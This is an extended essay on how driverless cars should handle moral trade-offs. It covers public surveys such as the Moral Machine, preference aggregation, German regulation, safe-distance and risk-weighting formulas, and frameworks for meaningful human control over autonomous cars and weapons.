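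The team also released previously unpublished data. After finishing the dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine factors, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own choices, and the reply reports the final settings of 585,531 people who moved at least one. They still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. The most common setting for sex, fitness and social status was equal treatment, although the same visitors had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas. The team suggested that those choices reflected an implicit bias, and that visitors would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it.

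Under both methods, therefore, most people do not want cars to choose by sex, fitness or status. The results conflict on age, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and elderly people treated equally. Their study seems the better guide to a public rule, because they asked participants directly about policy and used samples closer to the general population. In 2017, a German ethics commission had also rejected choosing by age or other personal features.

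The result on status is the most troubling for anyone training a machine, because a system that learns from forced choices can learn a bias that the people who made those choices reject when asked about it directly.

### Turning answers into votes

Noothigattu and colleagues, who include three of the Moral Machine's creators, used its data to build a system that could make moral choices for a driverless car. The data contained 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 visitors. The system would act only if every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law did not determine what the car should do.

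It begins with a separate preference model for each voter. A list of 23 numbers describes each outcome, including how many characters of each type it affects, whether they are passengers, and whether they are crossing legally. The model gives each number a weight, and the weighted sum is the outcome's score. The probability that the voter chooses outcome x over outcome z is:

P(x over z) = Φ(β · x − β · z)

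In this formula, β is the voter's list of weights and Φ is a function that turns the difference in scores into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 84%. The software finds the weights that best fit the voter's answers.

A car has no time to run more than a million models in an emergency, so the researchers average all the voters' weights in advance into one summary model. When a dilemma arises, the car scores the outcomes with the summary model and chooses the one with the highest score.

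Voting rules can produce different winners from the same preferences, so the designers' choice of rule could be contested. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that their summary model avoids this problem. The outcome with the highest score wins, or ties for first place, under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions. However, the theorem applies only to the imaginary electorate that the summary model represents. The averaging used to build the model determines how real voters' disagreements count.

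Suppose a car can save either two adults or one child. The weights below are invented, and the scores count the people saved.

| Voter | Weight per person | Extra weight per child | Two adults | One child | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Adults |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Adults |
| C | 1 | 6 | 2 | 7 | Child |
| Summary | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Child |

Two of the three voters favour the adults, but the summary model saves the child because C gives children so much weight. An election among the three individual models would save the adults. A and B each favour the adults with 84% probability and C almost never does, so the average probability of favouring them is 56%.

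Such reversals were rare in the Moral Machine data. In 3,000 test cases, the summary model chose the same winner as an estimated election among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options, and 95.1% of the time when there were ten. These figures measure agreement between models, not whether the choices were morally right or matched what the real voters would have chosen. The individual models were built from only about 14 answers per person. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters, models built from 30 answers each produced the correct winner only 84.3% of the time.

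Averaging can also leave a minority with no influence. If 60% of voters want to favour people who cross legally and 40% give exactly the opposite weight to legality, the average favours legal crossers, and the minority loses every case in which legality is the only difference between the groups. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) raises this worry in its title. Elections can have the same effect, but they are repeated, whereas the car would apply the result of a single poll until somebody updated it.

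A later project came closer to using considered judgements. Several of the same researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, to decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom compared up to 100 pairs of options. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, the resulting models predicted the voters' choices with roughly 90% accuracy. These voters knew the work and had a stake in it. It would be much harder to find a similar group for driving, which affects nearly everyone.

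The system also lacks information needed for ordinary driving. As its creators acknowledge, the Moral Machine data contains no probabilities or degrees of harm. Its millions of answers concern deaths that are certain to occur, so they cannot be used to determine how much extra risk to a cyclist would be justified by saving a car's passenger a minute.

### Does popular mean right?

John Harris, a bioethicist at the University of Manchester, attacked the whole approach in "The Immoral Machine" (2020). In his account, researchers find out what the public prefers, present this as public acceptance, and treat that acceptance as moral permission to program cars to spare some people and condemn others. He argued that every step fails. The last failure is the most serious, because a pedestrian who would be killed under the popular rule has not agreed to it, and other people cannot agree for her.

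The philosopher Hubert Etienne extended the criticism to the voting system in 2021. An algorithm can find the option that best fits a set of preferences, but it doesn't follow that this option is right. He also thought the Moral Machine experiment had narrowed public debate about driverless cars and pushed other moral issues aside. A thought experiment from Bigman and Gray supports the main objection. If the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would take that as a reason to build racist cars.

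Awad and colleagues, the Moral Machine team, had written from the start that public preferences need not be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy", and they stated in their supplement that they do not endorse valuing some people above others. They argued that policymakers should know what the public thinks so that they can explain any departure from it and prepare for the anger that would follow if, for example, a car sacrificed a child.

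This is a good defence of the experiment, but it does not protect the voting system, in which the public's averaged preferences do make the decision. Noothigattu and colleagues defend that system differently, arguing that the vote applies only to cases the law does not cover and that engineers can add further principles over time. If those principles already excluded status, sex and race, the vote would choose only among permissible options, and Harris's objection would lose much of its force. Democracies settle many questions this way. But the principles that determine which options are permissible cannot come from the voting data.

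### Approving of a car and buying it

Answers also depend on whether researchers ask people to judge a car or to buy one. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) describes six online surveys of people in the United States. In one, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, approval averaged 23% when the sacrifice would save just one pedestrian.

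The researchers then asked people how likely they would be to buy such a car if the other passenger were a family member. On a scale up to 100, the median answer was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties. Participants still thought the car that minimised casualties was more moral. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a choice for other people's cars, but only 33 for their own.

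This is a social dilemma, because each buyer has a reason to choose the protective car even if everyone would be safer with the other kind. Governments often solve such problems by imposing a rule, such as requiring children to be vaccinated before they start school. But participants tended to oppose a legal requirement for cars, and the median likelihood of buying one fell from 59 without regulation to 21 with it.

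Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that regulation might cause more deaths than it prevented by delaying the adoption of safer cars. In a hypothetical case, driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and a self-sacrifice rule would prevent 10 more. Delaying the cars by one month would then lead to about 83 deaths, more than the rule would prevent in eight years.

That danger is real if people's stated preferences predict what they do, but the evidence for this is weak. The researchers paid participants 25 cents to imagine buying a car that nobody could yet buy, and warned that attitudes might change. The dilemma also depends on passengers choosing their own software. People who hail a driverless taxi do not, although they could still choose a company that promises to protect its passengers first.

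Training a car on people's choices is difficult because the surveys show a conflict between their moral judgements and their buying decisions. A car trained on the moral judgements would learn to sacrifice one passenger for ten pedestrians, while one trained on the buying decisions would learn to protect the passenger. The moral judgements better serve the purpose of consulting the public, since buyers are looking after their own interests and the pedestrians have no part in the sale. But carmakers have a strong incentive to use the buying decisions because they have to sell the cars.

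### The Ethical Decision Head

Engineers can train a machine through reinforcement learning from human feedback instead of asking people to vote. People compare pairs of actions, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the rewards in training. Developers widely use the technique for language models, and researchers have also given those models Moral Machine dilemmas. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a Stony Brook University study published in August, applied the technique to a driverless car's choices in emergencies.

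The Ethical Decision Head is a neural network that takes over when braking can no longer prevent a collision. It can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. A codebook defined the correct answer under two moral theories. The utilitarian answer was whichever action would hit the fewest pedestrians, and the Kantian answer was always to stay on course.

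Two college students with no training in these theories compared pairs of actions and said which was more ethical. If the reward model gives actions A and B the scores R(A) and R(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The learned score made up 70% of the reward that trained the network, and built-in safety constraints made up the rest.

The Kantian version learned to stay on course every time. Mbrice and colleagues rightly treat this only as a check that the training worked, because a program that ignored the scenario would have done equally well. Always staying on course is also a crude version of Kant, whose ethics contains no general duty to keep driving straight.

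The utilitarian version matched the codebook in only 42.5% of test scenarios. When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained the network directly on rewards from the simulated environment, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They concluded that the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over redirecting harm, even when redirecting it would have reduced casualties. Psychologists use the term "omission bias" for the tendency to judge harmful actions more severely than harmful omissions. If the researchers are right, the network had accurately learned how people judge in practice.

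The results offer only weak support for that conclusion. The network trained on human feedback never swerved left, although a program that always did so would have matched the codebook's correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios. A preference for self-sacrifice does not obviously explain why the network would swerve right but never left. Mbrice and colleagues also report that the reward model overfitted to noise in the ratings, so it learned accidental patterns along with any real preferences. Some of what they describe as human morality may be the result of a training failure.

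They say the findings concern only these two raters, whose individual quirks the study cannot separate from wider human tendencies. The network also did not drive a car, even in simulation. Each scenario was a list of 40 numbers in a format compatible with CARLA, a driving simulator, and the network made a single choice with braking and accelerating disabled.

Before training begins, researchers running a larger study would still have to decide whether the raters or the codebook should determine what counts as a mistake when they disagree. The accuracy figures measure agreement with a rule for counting casualties, so a network that departed from the rule because most people do would score badly. Someone who wants machines to learn from the public would call that network a success and would test it against new judgements from many more people.

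## Settling the trade-offs in advance

Before Mbrice and colleagues could count their network's mistakes, they had to decide which answers were correct. A third group of researchers and lawyers thinks people should make all such decisions openly, before the cars go on sale. In this group's view, a driving system needs no more moral insight than a lift that won't start when overloaded. Legislators, regulators and engineers would decide how a car may divide danger between people, and the car would only calculate which path fits their decision.

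Settling the trade-offs in advance gives the people who write a rule months to think about it and to ask cyclists for their views. The philosopher Patrick Lin says that designers who have the time to get a decision right bear more responsibility for a bad outcome. An injured person also knows whose decision to challenge, and a legislature can change every car at once by changing the rule.

### From crash dilemmas to everyday risk

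Much of the early debate was about what rule a car should follow in an unavoidable crash. The model was the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, argued in 2016 that research should go beyond this, because a trolley problem has two options with certain outcomes and driving rarely does. A car may estimate a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70% chance that a pedestrian there would run into the road, and a 98% chance that the next lane is empty. To decide whether to change lanes, it has to weigh a 63% chance that someone runs out against a 2% chance that another vehicle is alongside. That requires a figure for how bad each collision would be, and choosing those figures is a moral judgement.

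Even a car's position in its lane involves such a judgement. A 2014 Google patent describes a car that, when between a lorry and a small car, moves away from the lorry, presumably because hitting the small car would do less damage. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes and lorry drivers slightly fewer, although nobody had consulted either group.

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, reached a similar conclusion from the mathematics of planning. She expected driverless cars to use a partially observed Markov decision process, a model for a machine that acts repeatedly without seeing everything around it. The car keeps a probability for each possible state of the road and follows a policy π, which assigns an action to every such set of probabilities. Training looks for the policy with the highest value:

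V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over everything the car is unsure about, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The car makes a long series of small choices, each affecting the next. To teach it an answer to a trolley problem, engineers would have to run it through hundreds or thousands of similar dilemmas and reward the right response each time. As Roff put it, "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help." She wanted critics to question the engineers who choose a car's objectives.

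She is right about where the moral decision enters, but the dilemmas are still useful. Somebody has to decide whether the penalty for hitting two people should be twice the penalty for hitting one, and a trolley problem isolates that question. It can also expose a bad rule. If a car that always minimised harm had to hit one of two motorcyclists, it would hit the one wearing a helmet.

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked people in Germany about ordinary traffic instead. Each participant saw a driverless car between two other road users and could move it sideways through 99 positions. A collision was least likely in the middle position, and its probability grew exponentially as the car moved towards either side. Any collision would kill everyone involved. Krügel and Uhl varied the number of people in the neighbouring cars from one to five, sometimes replaced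 the car on the right with a cyclist, and asked some participants to imagine riding in the driverless car.

On average, participants moved the car closer to the vehicle with fewer people in it, accepting a higher chance of a crash than if they had left it in the middle, in order to endanger fewer lives. They shifted an empty driverless car by only about nine of the 99 positions when the numbers went from equal to five against one. Participants who imagined themselves inside the car made nearly the same choice, although it raised their own risk. Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference was clear only when the car on the other side held four or five people.

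Krügel and Uhl suggest that the conflict Bonnefon and colleagues found, between the cars people approve of and the cars they would buy, may be weaker when the risks are small. That is plausible, but it is easy to accept a tiny imaginary risk in a survey. More than half of the 4,104 people recruited also failed a comprehension check, and the 1,807 who remained may no longer represent the population. Even with these doubts, people who understood the task did not treat the lowest number of crashes as the only goal. A company that programs its cars purely to avoid collisions has therefore made a contestable choice about how to distribute risk.

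### The German rules of 2017

Germany was the first country to turn this position into official guidelines. In 2016 its transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, whose 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and a bishop. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, led it. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules.

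Under these rules, authorities may license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, which the Commission called a positive balance of risks. British law instead compares the system with a competent and careful driver. If danger is unavoidable, the car must accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people. It may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, which rules out the preferences for sparing the young and the fit that the Moral Machine recorded.

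The next three sentences of the rule on personal features are harder to apply. They prohibit offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. They also forbid people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved.

The ban on offsetting fits German constitutional law. In 2006 the constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, partly because the law violated the passengers' human dignity. General programming may seem different because nobody knows in advance who will be hit. A rule that reduces injuries overall can make everyone safer, which gives each person a reason to accept it.

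That distinction is hard to maintain in software. The same line of code is a general rule when an engineer writes it and a choice between particular people when a car carries it out. The justification also depends on everyone sharing the benefit. Someone who cycles everywhere gains little from a rule that reduces total injuries by moving risk from cars to bicycles.

The Commission considered a true dilemma, in which the car must choose between one human life and another, too dependent on the particular situation for anyone to program an ethically unquestionable answer. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may decide afterwards that he was not to blame. An engineer who writes the same choice into software months earlier cannot claim to have panicked. The Commission's concession is serious because the car will do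 something in such a case even if nobody has chosen what. If it brakes and stays in its lane by default, that default determines who gets hurt.

### What the law kept

The German parliament passed its Autonomous Driving Act in 2021. The government's bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), required an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce damage. If harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and put human life first. If it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The Library of Congress's summary of the adopted Act (2021) describes the same priority for life and the same ban.

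The law therefore adopted the Commission's rules on property and on personal features. Its conditions do not cover weighing victims against one another or protecting uninvolved people, and they leave open whether a car may endanger one person to spare five. A designer could read the duty to reduce damage as a reason to protect the larger group, or the constitution's guarantee of human dignity as a reason not to. The ban on using personal characteristics is also unclear in scope, since it isn't obvious whether a motorcyclist's helmet counts as one.

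According to the notes to the Deutscher Bundestag bill, the government preferred an abstract rule because any list of particular dilemmas would have gaps. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) refers to the Act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. That description is fair, since legislators excluded a few answers that nearly everyone rejects and left the rest to manufacturers and the authorities that approve their cars.

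The Act has had little practical testing. Parliament's research service reported in May 2026 that cars able to drive without human supervision could operate only in areas the authorities had approved, and that manufacturers had not introduced them in significant numbers (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Autonomes Fahren*, 2026).

An expert group appointed by the European Commission and chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon published 20 recommendations in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). It paid more attention than the German rules to ordinary driving. Because pedestrians and cyclists are more exposed to injury, the group thought that cars might have to adapt around them, for example by slowing down or leaving more space, to give them the same protection as everyone else. It did not try to specify whom a car should hit in a dilemma. It considered a car's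 behaviour in a crash acceptable if it resulted from how the car distributed risk at all times to improve safety and equality between groups of road users.

This is a better answer to dilemmas than the Commission's, because it covers the seconds before a crash as well as the crash itself. But it makes the moral choice depend entirely on how risk is distributed in everyday driving, so somebody has to specify that distribution precisely enough for a computer to follow.

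### A safe distance in one formula

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a driving-technology company, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rules express ordinary principles of careful driving, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly, as formulas that software can check.

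The rule for following another car assumes the worst case within stated limits. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes some time to respond, may be accelerating in the meantime, and then brakes with at least a certain force. The minimum safe distance is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2c

Here v is the rear car's speed, u is the front car's speed, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. After that, b is the rear car's minimum braking rate, and c is the front car's maximum braking rate. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

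Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The result depends heavily on how hard the designers assume that the rear car will brake:

| Assumed braking by the rear car | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Front car's stopping distance | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 7.75 m | 32.0 m | 14.1 m | 25.7 m |
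| 6 m/s² | 7.75 m | 21.3 m | 14.1 m | 15.0 m |

Both gaps are "safe" according to the formula. If the designers assume braking of 6 m/s² but a wet road limits the car to 4, a car following at 15 metres can hit the stopped car ahead at about 33 km/h. The larger gap protects against this, but it reduces the number of cars a road can carry and makes other drivers more likely to cut in. The braking figure therefore determines how much risk people accept in return for faster traffic. A manufacturer's engineers would normally choose a number like this without consulting anyone.

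The formula's strength is that an inspector can read it, recalculate the gap and argue about each assumption. It guarantees only that a car that obeys the rules should never cause a crash, provided that its sensors are right and other road users stay within the assumed limits. Someone else may still crash into it. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) notes that critics find the assumptions about other road users too simple for mixed traffic.

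Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also treats every situation as either safe or unsafe. It sets a minimum sideways distance, so a car that cannot keep that distance while overtaking a cyclist has to wait. If several ways of overtaking meet the minimum, the rules do not determine how to share the remaining risk between the cyclist and the people in the cars.

### A planner that weighs risks

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich designed a planner to do that in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023). Like the simple cost function for the cyclist case, it multiplies the probability of harm to each person by its severity to get that person's risk on each path. The planner then combines five principles:

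- minimise the total risk to everyone
- give priority to the person who is worst off
- treat people equally, by keeping their risks close together
- take account of who is responsible for creating the danger
- reject paths that put anyone above a maximum acceptable risk

The cyclist example from the beginning shows how these principles can conflict. On path A the car passes close to the bicycle, and on path B it swings wide. The risks below are invented and are given as expected serious injuries per million passes.

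| Path | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Passenger | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

A car that minimises total injuries takes path A, because it causes one fewer injury per million passes. A car that protects the worst-off person takes path B, because nobody there faces a risk above 2.5. Equal treatment also favours B, because the three risks are closer together.

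Combining the principles requires weights. Suppose the planner gives the total risk a weight of w and the highest individual risk a weight of 1 − w. Path A then scores 4w + 3(1 − w), or 3 + w, and path B scores 5w + 2.5(1 − w), or 2.5 + 2.5w. The car takes the path with the lower score, which is A if w is greater than one-third and B if it is smaller. An engineer who changed w from 0.3 to 0.4 would switch the car to path A and move most of the risk onto the cyclist, and passengers would be unlikely to notice.

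The other two principles can change the result again. A maximum acceptable risk of 2.8 would rule out path A, and a maximum of 2.4 would rule out both paths, so the car would have to stay behind the bicycle. The table leaves out the delay and danger of waiting there. Responsibility is harder to turn into a number. Krügel and Uhl point out that cyclists impose less risk on others than motorists do, which could justify giving cyclists extra protection. If the planner therefore gave half weight to the risks to the passenger and the oncoming driver, the totals would be 3.5 for A and 3.0 for B, so even a car that minimised the total would now take path B.

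Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Compared with a version that counted only the risk to people in its own car, it reduced the risk to other road users and increased the risk to its own passengers. Simulations like these can show that the planner redistributes risk as its designers intended, but not that its injury estimates would hold on a real street or that the designers chose the right weights.

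### Who may choose the weights?

In practice, programmers choose the weights unless somebody else does. Technical University of Munich's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the German Commission, includes the line "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies." The German rules take the crudest choices away from programmers but leave the braking assumption and w open.

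The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes three roles in any decision about risk: the people exposed to it, the people who benefit and the people who decide. On path A, the cyclist bears most of the risk, the passenger saves time, and the manufacturer, which sells its service to the passenger, decides. This is a good reason to take the decision away from the manufacturer, even if its engineers are conscientious.

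A public commission is an improvement, although its membership matters. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen and the president of Germany's largest motoring club. Its membership list includes a consumer representative, but nobody from a cyclists' or pedestrians' organisation. However, one of the commission's rules is that the guidance on programming should be public and that an independent body should review it.

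As another source of legitimacy, Krügel and Uhl suggest training a driving algorithm on the judgements of a representative sample to build a consensus about acceptable risk. Their questions suit driving better than the Moral Machine's because they include probability. The proposal doesn't solve the problem of minorities, since a representative sample of a country where most people drive would consist mostly of drivers.

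The best version of the position probably combines these methods. Surveys could inform a legislature, which would set the maximum risk and the priority for vulnerable people. A regulator would translate these into numbers, publish them and revise them as injuries accumulate. The numbers would be no more arbitrary than the manufacturers' own, although manufacturers might still object to them on that ground. Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. The notes to the Deutscher Bundestag bill let manufacturers declare their own compliance for a transitional period where the authorities cannot yet check a technical requirement.

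### Cases that nobody foresaw

Rules made in advance may fail in situations that no one imagined when writing them. This is less of a problem for a risk formula than for a list of dilemmas, because the formula applies to any situation, even an unusual one such as a cow on a motorway, as long as the car can estimate the probability and severity of harm.

But the car can apply the formula only to what it has recognised. Chen and colleagues recount that the software in an Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 detected her about six seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her. No choice of weights would have helped, because the planner could not predict where she was going. Roff makes the same point about learning systems in general, arguing that training on many familiar episodes does not guarantee how a system will perform in an unfamiliar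 one.

German law deals with this partly by keeping cars away from places they cannot handle. For example, if a car cannot follow the traffic rules at an unguarded level crossing, the notes to the Deutscher Bundestag bill say the authorities may have to leave that crossing out of its operating area. The car must also recognise when it reaches its limits, switch on its hazard lights and stop in the safest place it can find. If a broken traffic light stays red, a person outside the car can approve a manoeuvre that would normally break the rules.

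These measures work well when the car is stationary or has time to slow down, but they are little help if a lorry appears around a bend while the car is halfway past a cyclist. The notes therefore exclude sudden problems in moving traffic from the provision for outside help, leaving the car to resolve them alone. People can settle that trade-off in advance only by giving the car a general rule, and the rule helps only if the car perceives the lorry in time.

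### Can a learned driver follow the rule?

Everything so far assumes that the software has a place to put the rule. An end-to-end network has no explicit trade-off weight that an engineer can set to 0.3 or an inspector can read. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving anticipated part of this problem by ruling out self-learning systems that undermine its other rules. Developers can try to comply in three main ways.

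Engineers can build the trade-offs into a system's training. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025), by Dianzhao Li and Ostap Okhrin, describes a reinforcement-learning program trained with a penalty that combined the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm. Dangerous events are rare in recorded traffic, so the program replayed them more often during training. Li and Okhrin reported that it reduced risk compared with baseline methods. The learned part of the system only chose targets, which conventional software turned into steering and braking.

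Training of this kind usually maximises the expected reward while keeping the expected harm below a limit, so the limit applies to an average. A car could meet an overall limit of 2.5 injuries per million passes while giving cyclists very little room on narrow bridges, if it gave them plenty on wide roads. The network may also behave differently on roads unlike those it was trained on, and nobody can correct this by changing one weight.

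Developers can instead put a separate check between the network and the steering, as Arkin's governor stood between a robot's software and its weapon. The check might use the distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and replace any path that violates them. In January 2026 Nvidia described a related arrangement for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, in which a conventional safety system runs in parallel with an end-to-end network, though a person still has to supervise the car. Such a check can enforce a minimum distance or a maximum risk, but it needs its own reliable picture of the road, and the network still chooses among the paths the check allows. If the maximum individual risk is 2.8, the check blocks path A, but the network may still pass the cyclist in a way that exposes them to a risk of 2.7.

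The remaining method is to treat the rule as a requirement on behaviour and test whether cars meet it. Injury records would take too long, because a million passes would injure about three cyclists on path A and about one on path B, and chance could easily hide the difference. Clearance, the room a car leaves beside the bicycle, is much faster to measure. A regulator could run a car through ten thousand simulated passes, varying the width of the road and the oncoming traffic, and record the clearance in each. The Commission's proposal for a neutral body with a central catalogue of scenarios would suit this well. The scenarios would have to change regularly, because a developer who knew them could train the car to pass the test without changing how it drives elsewhere.

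People can therefore set limits on an end-to-end driver in advance, but making it apply a particular trade-off within those limits is much harder. If legislators want w to be 0.3, they can require a planner that contains w, or accept a network that behaves, on average, much like such a planner in the situations tested.

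## Keeping a person in control

A self-driving car can pass every test a regulator sets and still injure someone in a situation that nobody tested. Defenders of human control would ask whether the car was responding to anything people care about, and whether anyone involved understood it well enough to answer for the injury. Some do not insist that a person steer or even watch. In the most developed version of their view, a machine may act by itself as long as its behaviour responds to human reasons and some person can rightly see herself as responsible for it.

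The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where the British campaign group Article 36 was using it by 2013. Many governments and scholars adopted it without agreeing on what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in a way that engineers could design for.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it can recognise strong reasons and act on them, and if that process is their own. A man whose agoraphobia keeps him from going outside to help an injured neighbour sees the reason but can't act on it. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Someone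 who settles an important matter by tossing a coin remains responsible, because she chose to rely on the coin. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process by which people act, and apply the same two tests to the people and the machine together.

### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed the idea from Robert Nozick, who argued that a person knows something only if her belief would change with the facts. Suppose a commander wants to avoid killing children and relies on a drone's software to detect them. The software tracks the facts if it would report children whenever they were present and only then. The drone must also act on the commander's reasons, holding fire when the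 software reports children and changing its behaviour if her reasons change.

Tracking therefore depends on what a system would do in other circumstances, which may not be clear from its record. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on new photographs, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. They don't require a system to be perfect, but people have to decide how reliable it must be for each purpose. A care robot, for instance, should probably respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

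A machine can be under human control when it tracks the reasons of someone other than its user. A car programmed not to exceed the speed limit, even when its owner wants to, may still be under human control because it tracks the reasons of the legislators who set the limit.

Under the tracing condition, at least one person who helps to design or use the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Responsibility can start well before the harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

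The same person has to understand both what a weapon can do and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends misuse, yet this leaves a responsibility gap, where no one can fairly be blamed for the harm.

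### A driverless taxi and a loitering drone

The passenger in a driverless taxi may be asleep, so any human control has to come from elsewhere. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think an automated car should track all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, though not one driver's personal interpretation of them. A taxi that gives cyclists plenty of room might do so because it recognises them, or because the roads in its training data were wide. To find out, a tester would have to put a wobbling cyclist on a narrow road and see whether the taxi waits. A city could also meet this requirement by changing the road. If the taxi had its own lane, it would never encounter cyclists, so its inability to handle them would matter much less.

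A safety manager at the taxi company who decides when the cars go out could satisfy the tracing condition if she knows from tests that they recognise cyclists poorly in low sun, and accepts that any resulting injury would be her responsibility. If only the perception engineers know about the problem, and they assume that somebody else has dealt with it, the company fails the condition even though all its staff are conscientious. The condition requires an understanding of what the system can do and what may result from using it. Nobody could explain every movement of an end-to-end network, but a manager could have this understanding without being able to interpret the network's weights, provided that the tests let her predict where it will fail.

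A loitering drone circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in 2025 that one Russian model, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Suppose that a more cautious army requires an operator to approve each strike. The software marks a lorry on her screen, and she has four seconds to decide from a blurred image. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote an earlier description of such a task as "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". If the lorry were full of schoolchildren, the software might still mark it and the operator would still press the button, so tracking fails. Tracing fails too if she doesn't know how the software identifies lorries and her commander assumes that she is checking, because then nobody's understanding guides the strike, even though a person causes it.

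Now suppose another drone has no operator. It patrols a stretch of open sea for two hours and attacks only one class of warship. The commander who launches it has seen in trials how often it confuses ships, has checked that no civilian traffic is nearby, and knows she will answer for what it hits. This drone might meet both conditions, but it would still have to respond properly if a fishing boat strayed into the area or a warship surrendered.

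Some defenders of human control would reject that second drone. The philosopher Peter Asaro and others hold that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda, a military lawyer, argued that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep enough control without an operator at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that commanders understand these weapons well enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to assess before a launch, including whether the drone can comply with the law in that place, whether her staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded in 2018 that a robot deciding to attack without supervision in an unstructured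 setting would not be under meaningful human control, but they left open whether later weapons could be.

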